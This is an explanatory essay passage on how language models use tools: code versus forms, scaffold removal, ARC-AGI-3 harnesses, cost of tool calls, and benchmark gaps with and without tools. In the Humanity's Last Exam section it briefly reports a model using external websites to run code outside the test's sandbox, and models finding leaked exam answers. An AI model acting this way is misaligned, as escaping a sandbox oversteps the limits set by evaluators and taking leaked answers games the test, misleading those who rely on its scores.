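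Code averaged 77.0% across all 14 models, slightly below the 78.6% for forms, because three models scored lower with code. Without those three, code averaged 82.3% and forms 78.0%.

Code averaged 71.4% on the benchmark's parallel tasks, compared with 85.5% for forms. These tasks need several independent calls, as in the example of the circle and the square. The line-break mistake explains part of the gap, since programs with several calls usually take several lines. In a separate test of 32 tasks that needed between 7 and 48 calls each, code did at least as well as forms for 13 of the models.

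Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs a very large number of calls. With forms, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call on tasks needing up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy stayed at 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls with forms, so forms don't always fail at that length. Code also becomes cheaper once a task needs more than about 26 calls.

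Patel and colleagues also report that when they mixed the relevant tools with unrelated ones, for a total of 128, the average score for code rose by 5.5 points while the score for forms fell by 2.3. The rise is probably mostly noise, since the test had only 31 tasks and there is no obvious reason irrelevant tools would help a model. Code still scored lower, averaging about 78% compared with about 81% for forms.

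The study's main weakness is that its tools were stubs, placeholders that returned their own inputs. When the model called the tool for the circumference of the circle, it got back the radius, 7, instead of 43.98. A program that passed this result to the next function, as programs normally do, would have failed, so the model had to write the formula 2π × 7 into its program. A model using forms presumably had to work out the number itself. Some of code's 18.8-point lead on chains of 12 or more calls may therefore come from Python doing the arithmetic. The study also can't show how well models handle errors or surprising answers from real tools.

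The "bitter lesson" in the title is about how models call tools. Developers designed the forms specially for tool calls, whereas models learn to write code from an enormous amount of existing software. Both interfaces call the same functions, so a model that switches to code still relies on them.

### What developers have taken out

Some developers have gone further and removed tools or steps they once thought a model needed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, described one case on the Latent Space podcast in May 2025. Early versions of Claude Code used retrieval, in which software cut a project's files into pieces, indexed them by meaning, and gave the model the pieces that seemed closest to the user's question. Anthropic replaced this with what Cherny calls agentic search, in which the model looks through the files itself with ordinary commands such as grep, a text-search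 program from the 1970s. This removed the need for an index, which could go out of date. Cherny said agentic search worked much better, but that this judgement rested mostly on the team's impressions.

The hosting company Vercel reported a similar change in December 2025. Its internal agent for answering questions about company data had many specialised tools for finding the right tables and writing queries. Vercel removed about 80% of them and let the model use shell commands to explore the files that describe the data. On five test questions, the agent got all five right instead of four, and it was faster. Five questions are far too few to establish an improvement in accuracy, but the results suggest that the removed tools weren't contributing much.

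A third example comes from a contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI agents. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reports that one of three early prize winners got its best score with all the extra machinery in its program turned off. The team also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores, which makes it hard to tell in advance which parts of a scaffold help.

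These developers all removed software that had made choices for the model, but they kept the programs that did exact work. Claude Code still depends on grep, and Vercel's agent still sends its queries to a database. Claude Code also kept plenty of scaffolding, including the large file of conditions that Marcus found in its leaked source.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can still matter a lot, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with humans.

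The adaptation goes back to a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official test, although it could finish much longer commercial games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace much of the low score to the model's memory. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

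OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and, instead of deleting old history, used compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Neither change gave the model information about the games or a tool for solving them.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was reporting results with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a Provider Adapter harness, which adds the two features OpenAI had asked for.

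| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is a guess. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the setup, but its figures for Gemini 4 Argon and the two GPT models match their adapter scores. If the guess is right, the setup changes which model comes first, because Fable leads by 11 points on the standard setup but is about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with adapters.

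GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on the setup than on reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Surprisingly, it scored twice as high there with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

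A good memory is a very different scaffold from a strategy people wrote for a particular game. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Sutton would expect this failure, because the harness contained people's knowledge of one game. The adapter contains no such knowledge, and it helped on games that neither the model nor its developers had seen.

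Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims an even larger effect. It reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's list. But Strands is advertising a product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### Models that write their own tools

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. The model built new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, where nobody had supplied a maze solver, it first wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. A further program compared these predictions with what happened on the screen.

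It may not have needed one, though. With the provider adapter and no code, the same model completed almost every game. It tracked the rules in its own compact notation and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for lengthening and shortening coloured parts of a mechanism. It took fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This is evidence for absorption, since the model did in its own text the planning it could have given to a search program. However, the games are small and their rules never vary, so the plans are short compared with those that solvers handle.

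Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gave a smaller open model the same freedom to write tools. Each agent tests guesses about a game with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after it loses earlier parts of the conversation. The system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together, so it can't be credited to the scripts alone.

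These agents learned to write tools as part of learning to program. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a model for it directly. Earlier systems often had a strong model write a tool and a weaker one use it, so the writer got no feedback on whether its tools were usable. The new method, SMITH, trains one model, Qwen3 4B, on both jobs:

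- To practise building, the model sees four solved questions, for example about converting numbers between bases. It writes a Python function and a description of the function's inputs. Its reward depends mainly on how many of 16 harder questions a recent copy of the model can answer with that function.
- To practise using, the model sees the description of a tool but not the code, and has to answer a question by calling it. A vague description makes this harder, so the model learns to write clear ones.

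Training covered 13 kinds of problem. On ten other kinds, the trained model averaged 79.9%, compared with 55.7% for the untrained version reasoning in text. It wrote about 100 tokens per answer instead of 3,206. A model with 30 billion weights that wrote tools without this training scored 74.1%.

The gain over a good scaffold was much smaller. With CRAFT, an elaborate procedure for writing and retrieving tools, the untrained 4B model scored 76.5%. Training beat this, the best hand-designed procedure in the comparison, by 3.4 points, a modest margin that fits Sutton's pattern. All 23 kinds of problem also came from one collection, and all have exact answers that a computer can check, which makes them unusually well suited to short Python programs.

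Many everyday jobs can't be reduced to a short list of rules, such as deciding which lines in a computer's log are worth waking an engineer for. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of tool for such jobs. A developer describes the job in ordinary language, and a compiler, a network with 4 billion weights, turns the description into a 23-megabyte file of extra weights. A small, fixed language model with 0.6 billion weights loads this file and does the job on the developer's own machine. The larger network runs only once, to build the tool.

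On the team's benchmark of such tasks, the small model with its compiled files got 73.78% right. Qwen3 32B, which needs about fifty times as much memory, got 68.70% from an ordinary prompt. However, the benchmark resembles the compiler's training data because GPT-5.2 wrote both. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, the small model no longer led but roughly matched Qwen3 32B, scoring 50.68% against 51.85%.

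Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write ordinary Python for 100 of the benchmark's jobs, with four test examples each. For 33 jobs, the Python failed all four examples, while the compiled weights got 63.6% of those examples right. This comparison favours the weights, because the team picked the jobs on which Python had failed completely, but it shows that some useful tools are easier to learn than to write as rules. Such a tool is narrow and separate from the general model, like a calculator, but all its skill comes from learning.

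### Scaffolds and the programs underneath

So far, the bitter lesson has mainly led developers to remove scaffolds that contained people's ideas about how to do a task. Claude Code's retrieval step decided what was relevant to a question, and Vercel's tools divided data analysis into steps. Better models could make these choices themselves. The same models still use grep, Python and databases, and they can now write small, exact programs for jobs that nobody had automated before.

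General scaffolds, such as memory and a safe place to run code, have been more durable, but models are becoming less dependent on them. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, as its models got better at writing useful notes. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way.

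If that happens, the adapter will no longer raise the score, but developers could still use it to save money. Testing GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and $17,000 with the adapter, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it.

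## Choosing between the model and the tool

A model that has a calculator, a solver and Python still has to decide for each task whether to use them. A developer faces the same decision when setting up a system. Either can compare the two routes by their expected cost:

expected cost = running cost + chance of error × harm of an error

The running cost covers tokens and computing, plus the value of any time people spend waiting. The harm is the loss a wrong answer causes, such as the hours staff spend correcting it.

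The tool route has three steps that can fail. The model has to pick a suitable tool and state the problem correctly. The input and the result have to pass between model and tool unchanged, including when the model copies the result into its answer. And the tool has to return a correct answer in time. If F, T and A are the chances that formalisation, transmission and answer go right, each given that the steps before it did, then

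chance of success = F × T × A

A good calculator brings A very close to 1 but has no effect on F, and little on T.

### A timetable and a bill

Suppose a university wants an exam timetable, and a mistake costs it $500 in staff time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so 24,000 tokens of reasoning cost 96 cents. Assume the model alone gets the timetable wrong 30% of the time. With a solver, it writes only 5,000 tokens. If F is 0.95, T is 0.99 and A is 0.98, the chance of success is about 92.2%.

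Suppose a shop's chatbot has to add $36 and $59, and a mistake costs $1. The model alone writes 10 tokens and is wrong one time in a thousand. With a calculator, it writes 50 tokens. The calculator never fails, F is 0.998, and T is 0.999.

| Task and route | Running cost | Chance of error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, model alone | $0.96 | 30% | $150.96 |
| Timetable, solver | $0.20 | 7.8% | $39.36 |
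| Bill, model alone | $0.0004 | 0.1% | $0.0014 |
| Bill, calculator | $0.0020 | 0.3% | $0.0050 |

The solver is much cheaper, and most of its cost comes from formalisation. Raising F to 0.99 would cut the expected cost to about $20, while a solver that never failed would cut it only to about $30.

The calculator loses, however much a mistake costs, because it is both dearer and less reliable here than the model alone. If the model alone were wrong 1% of the time, the calculator would be the more reliable route, and its extra cost would be worth paying once a mistake cost more than

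($0.0020 − $0.0004) / (0.01 − 0.003) ≈ $0.23

The error rates in both examples are invented, but the losses in formalisation and transmission are realistic. Even with a solver that never erred, GPT-4o got 18% of Guo and colleagues' longest puzzles wrong, though newer models probably lose less.

### Brooker's million at 2026 prices

Brooker estimated that counting the letter r in a word costs about a million times as much with a language model as with a line of code, which is, if anything, too low. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a 30-token question and a 10-token answer cost 0.064 cents. If the code takes a microsecond on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour, the model costs about 46 million times as much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives median prices of $2 and $10 for comparable models, which would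 reduce the ratio to about 12 million.

But the comparison holds only if the code already exists and runs without the model. If the model has to write it, 30 tokens of code bring the cost to 0.144 cents, more than twice the price of asking for the answer directly. The code is cheaper from the third word on. For a million words, direct answers from the model would cost about $640, while the finished program would take about a second.

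A model that calls a counting tool for each word doesn't get this saving, because it still has to write a request and read a result every time. The large cost advantage of exact programs therefore applies mainly to work they can do entirely without the model. For a single question, accuracy is usually a better reason to call a tool.

Waiting for a model to answer can cost a user more than the tokens it generates. At its highest reasoning effort, Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer and writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis. If it reasons at that speed throughout the wait, it uses about 24,000 tokens, which cost 95 cents. For someone whose time is worth $36 an hour, the wait costs another $2.32. Anthropic also sells a fast mode at twice the price and up to 2.5 times the speed, which would lower the total from about $3.27 to $2.83 at best.

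Tools can also be slow. A solver that returns nothing before the deadline has failed, even if it would have found the right answer an hour later.

### Calls that models make and miss

Whether a model needs a tool depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models try each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. If a model got a problem right all ten times, they counted the calculator as unnecessary for that model and problem. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The last column gives the share of all problems on which the model called the calculator needlessly or failed to call it when it was needed.

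| Model | Called it when needed | Called it when not needed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it couldn't. On 817 factual questions, the four models made the wrong decision about whether to use a search tool 31% to 42% of the time.

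Qwen3 4B has the best score in the last column, but Qwen3 8B probably made better decisions under the expected-cost rule. A needless calculator call wastes a fraction of a cent, while a missed one risks a wrong answer. The 8B model missed 140 necessary calls and the 4B model missed 581. Some of the "unnecessary" calls may have been useful, since a model that is wrong 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of passing all ten trials.

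Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could often predict whether a model needed the tool and whether it would call it, but the two predictions relied on almost unrelated patterns in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the models often register the need for a tool without acting on it. This conclusion may be too strong for arithmetic, where a classifier could do well just by detecting long numbers.

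Larger models make both kinds of mistake as well. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) split school word problems into those a model usually solved without tools and those it usually didn't, then let the model use tools on both. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the easy problems and rose from 12% to 63% on the hard ones. GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 95% on the easy problems and rose from 11% to 17% on the hard ones.

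These contrasts are probably exaggerated. If the same eight attempts were used both to sort the problems by difficulty and to measure unaided accuracy, luck would have raised the score on easy problems and lowered it on hard ones. The calls themselves can't easily explain GPT-5.2's loss. It made only one call per ten easy problems, so more than 40% of the answers that involved a call would have had to go wrong because of it. Simply having a tool in the prompt may have changed how the model answered.

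When every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models did so 37.5% of the time.

Even when a model is right to call a tool, it can pick the wrong one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, because similar tools crowded out the right one. Poor documentation also makes the choice harder. In one test from *OpaqueToolsBench*, models had to choose between unlabelled chess engines of different strengths. Across the whole benchmark, a method that rewrote tool descriptions after observing how the tools behaved outperformed earlier methods by an average of 18.6%.

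Search can introduce errors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model's own knowledge contained the right value for an identifier, but a web search returned a wrong one, which a program then used in a calculation. In other cases, a search found nothing and the model gave up on a question it might have answered from memory.

A higher average score can hide questions that a model gets wrong only when it uses tools. *ReVision* (2026) compared the large model Qwen3.5-397B with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised the model's average score on all six benchmarks but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

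### How training sets the threshold

Toolformer learned from examples of useful calls, but developers now often train models with rewards instead. The model attempts a problem many times, with and without tool calls, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that earned a reward.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer with five needless calls earns as much as one with none. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of rounds of tool calls rose by 65% during training of this kind. Subtracting a small amount λ for each call changes the incentive:

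reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of calls

With λ = 0.01, a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. This is the expected-cost rule again, with λ equal to the cost of a call divided by the harm of a mistake. A penalty of 0.01 suits calls that cost a cent and mistakes that cost a dollar. If a mistake costs $100 instead, the penalty should be 0.0001.

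Zeng and colleagues' own reward also balances correctness against the number of calls. It cut rounds of tool calls by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, without loss of accuracy. They also trained models on pairs of correct answers to prefer whichever used fewer calls. This reduced tool use by 82.8% in a 32-billion-weight model, and accuracy rose by 3%.

Fewer calls aren't always better, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) classes it as inefficient when a model uses Python to confirm something it has already worked out. But if the program catches a mistake one time in a hundred, and each mistake costs $10, the check is worth up to 10 cents. A developer who trains a model to use one threshold for calling tools can't know what a mistake will cost each user.

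### Better answers, thinner reasoning

A tool can make a model's answers more accurate but its explanations worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code tool. The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

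Among solutions with correct answers, all seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solutions when they had the tool, 48.8% on average compared with 46.2% without it. Some solutions searched for an answer numerically where the problem called for a derivation. To find the minimum of an expression, for instance, a model might try many values and report the smallest result, which doesn't prove that no other value gives a smaller one.

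GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the reasoning without tools better 52.4% of the time on average. The difference is small, and GPT-5 more often favoured the reasoning with tools for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. The gap between solutions with and without tools generally widened as the number of calls rose, but hard problems may lead to both more calls and weaker reasoning.

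How much this matters depends on what the user wants. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it, but a student who needs a proof still has a wrong answer if the number is right and the reasoning is flawed. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained one model to treat the tool's output as supporting evidence. Its reasoning improved, and its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than that of the ordinary tool-using version.

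### Scores with and without tools

If models are learning to do the work of tools, the gap between their scores with and without tools should shrink. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, allows this comparison over several generations of models. The questions are designed so that a quick web search won't answer them.

The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a summary of an earlier card called *Claude Mythos Preview*, and a table of developers' figures in R&D World (2026). The models are roughly in order of release. The last column is the gap divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without tools.

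| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Net share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

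Among the Claude models, the gap shrank by more than two thirds between February and September 2026, and tools removed a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Differences of a point or so mean little, since R&D World lists Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, at 59.0% and 64.5%.

Some of the narrowing may come from changes in the test. *Humanity's Last Exam*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens with tools and summarise its history as it went. Fable 5.1 was limited to 1 million tokens and could not summarise its history. It could open only web addresses that had come up in its searches or on pages it had visited. Anthropic added this restriction after finding that a model could use external websites to run its own code outside the test's sandbox.

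The score with tools stayed at about 65% from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, then rose to 74.2% with the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That page lists no score without tools, so the increase could have come from better use of tools, a better model or both.

Leaked answers can also inflate scores. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and removes credit when a model appears to have found an answer there. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more such cases. The same discussions could also have entered a newer model's training text, which would raise the score it gets without tools.

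Chartography, a chart-reading test, is better for separating the effects of computation and search than Humanity's Last Exam, which can't separate them because the models had both. In Chartography, models with tools could crop the image and run code on it in a container, but they couldn't search the web. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them, while Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them.

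About ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on the same test without tools, closing more than two thirds of the gap between its predecessor's scores without and with tools. This looks like rapid absorption. But reading a chart involves estimation, and the test accepts any answer within a range that experts set for each chart. A model can get much better at estimating without becoming as reliable as a calculator.

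In research mathematics, Mythos 5.1 already did almost as well without tools as with them. On 49 problems from June 2026, attempted four times each, it scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of five answers out of 196. These problems require a final answer that experts could derive in a paper, so few are likely to need billions of steps of computation.

Better models can narrow the gap with tools in both knowledge and calculation, except where a question needs fresh data. When a model can already do a sum reliably, a calculator is useful only for checking the answer.

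### What a fixed program guarantees

Accountants, hospitals and others who have to defend a result later have another reason to use a deterministic tool. An auditor with the same version and settings can rerun a calculation from two years ago and get the same result. Correcting the program also fixes every later case of the same kind.

Language models rarely give reproducible results, because they usually choose among likely tokens at random and developers withdraw old versions. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge. That model was no longer available when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Changing the judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays the same.

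Adding a deterministic tool doesn't make the whole system deterministic, because the model may write a different input next time or not call the tool at all. But if the software saves the exact input and the tool's version, anyone can repeat the call without the model and get the same result. This doesn't work for a search engine, because its results change from day to day.

*It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes ease of inspection part of the choice. The researchers gave each tool a penalty score based on how reliably it works, how easily a person can debug it and how complicated its inputs are. They prompted the model to draft up to four solutions, add up the penalties for each and choose the one with the lowest total that would still be accurate. On questions that either simple or opaque tools could answer, the average penalty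 fell for all five models, from 25.1 to 13.5 for GPT-4. The penalties are the researchers' own judgements and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but users can set different values for different jobs.

One of their example questions is which five authors had the most papers with "Large Language Models" in the title at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. A model might invent five names. A database query counts the papers exactly, and a person can read the query to see what it counted. But if the user wanted every paper about language models, the query would miss papers with only "LLMs" in the title. Rerunning it would not reveal the problem, because it would return the same wrong ranking every time.

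An auditor therefore has to check the input and the specification as well as the calculation. Pati and colleagues' graph-colouring problems, for example, may have contained hidden conditions. These checks matter more when many people rely on the same program. If a payroll program contains last year's tax rate, it will underpay or overpay every employee in the same way. Because the mistake is consistent, it is easy to trace and correct once somebody notices it, but it affects everyone until then.
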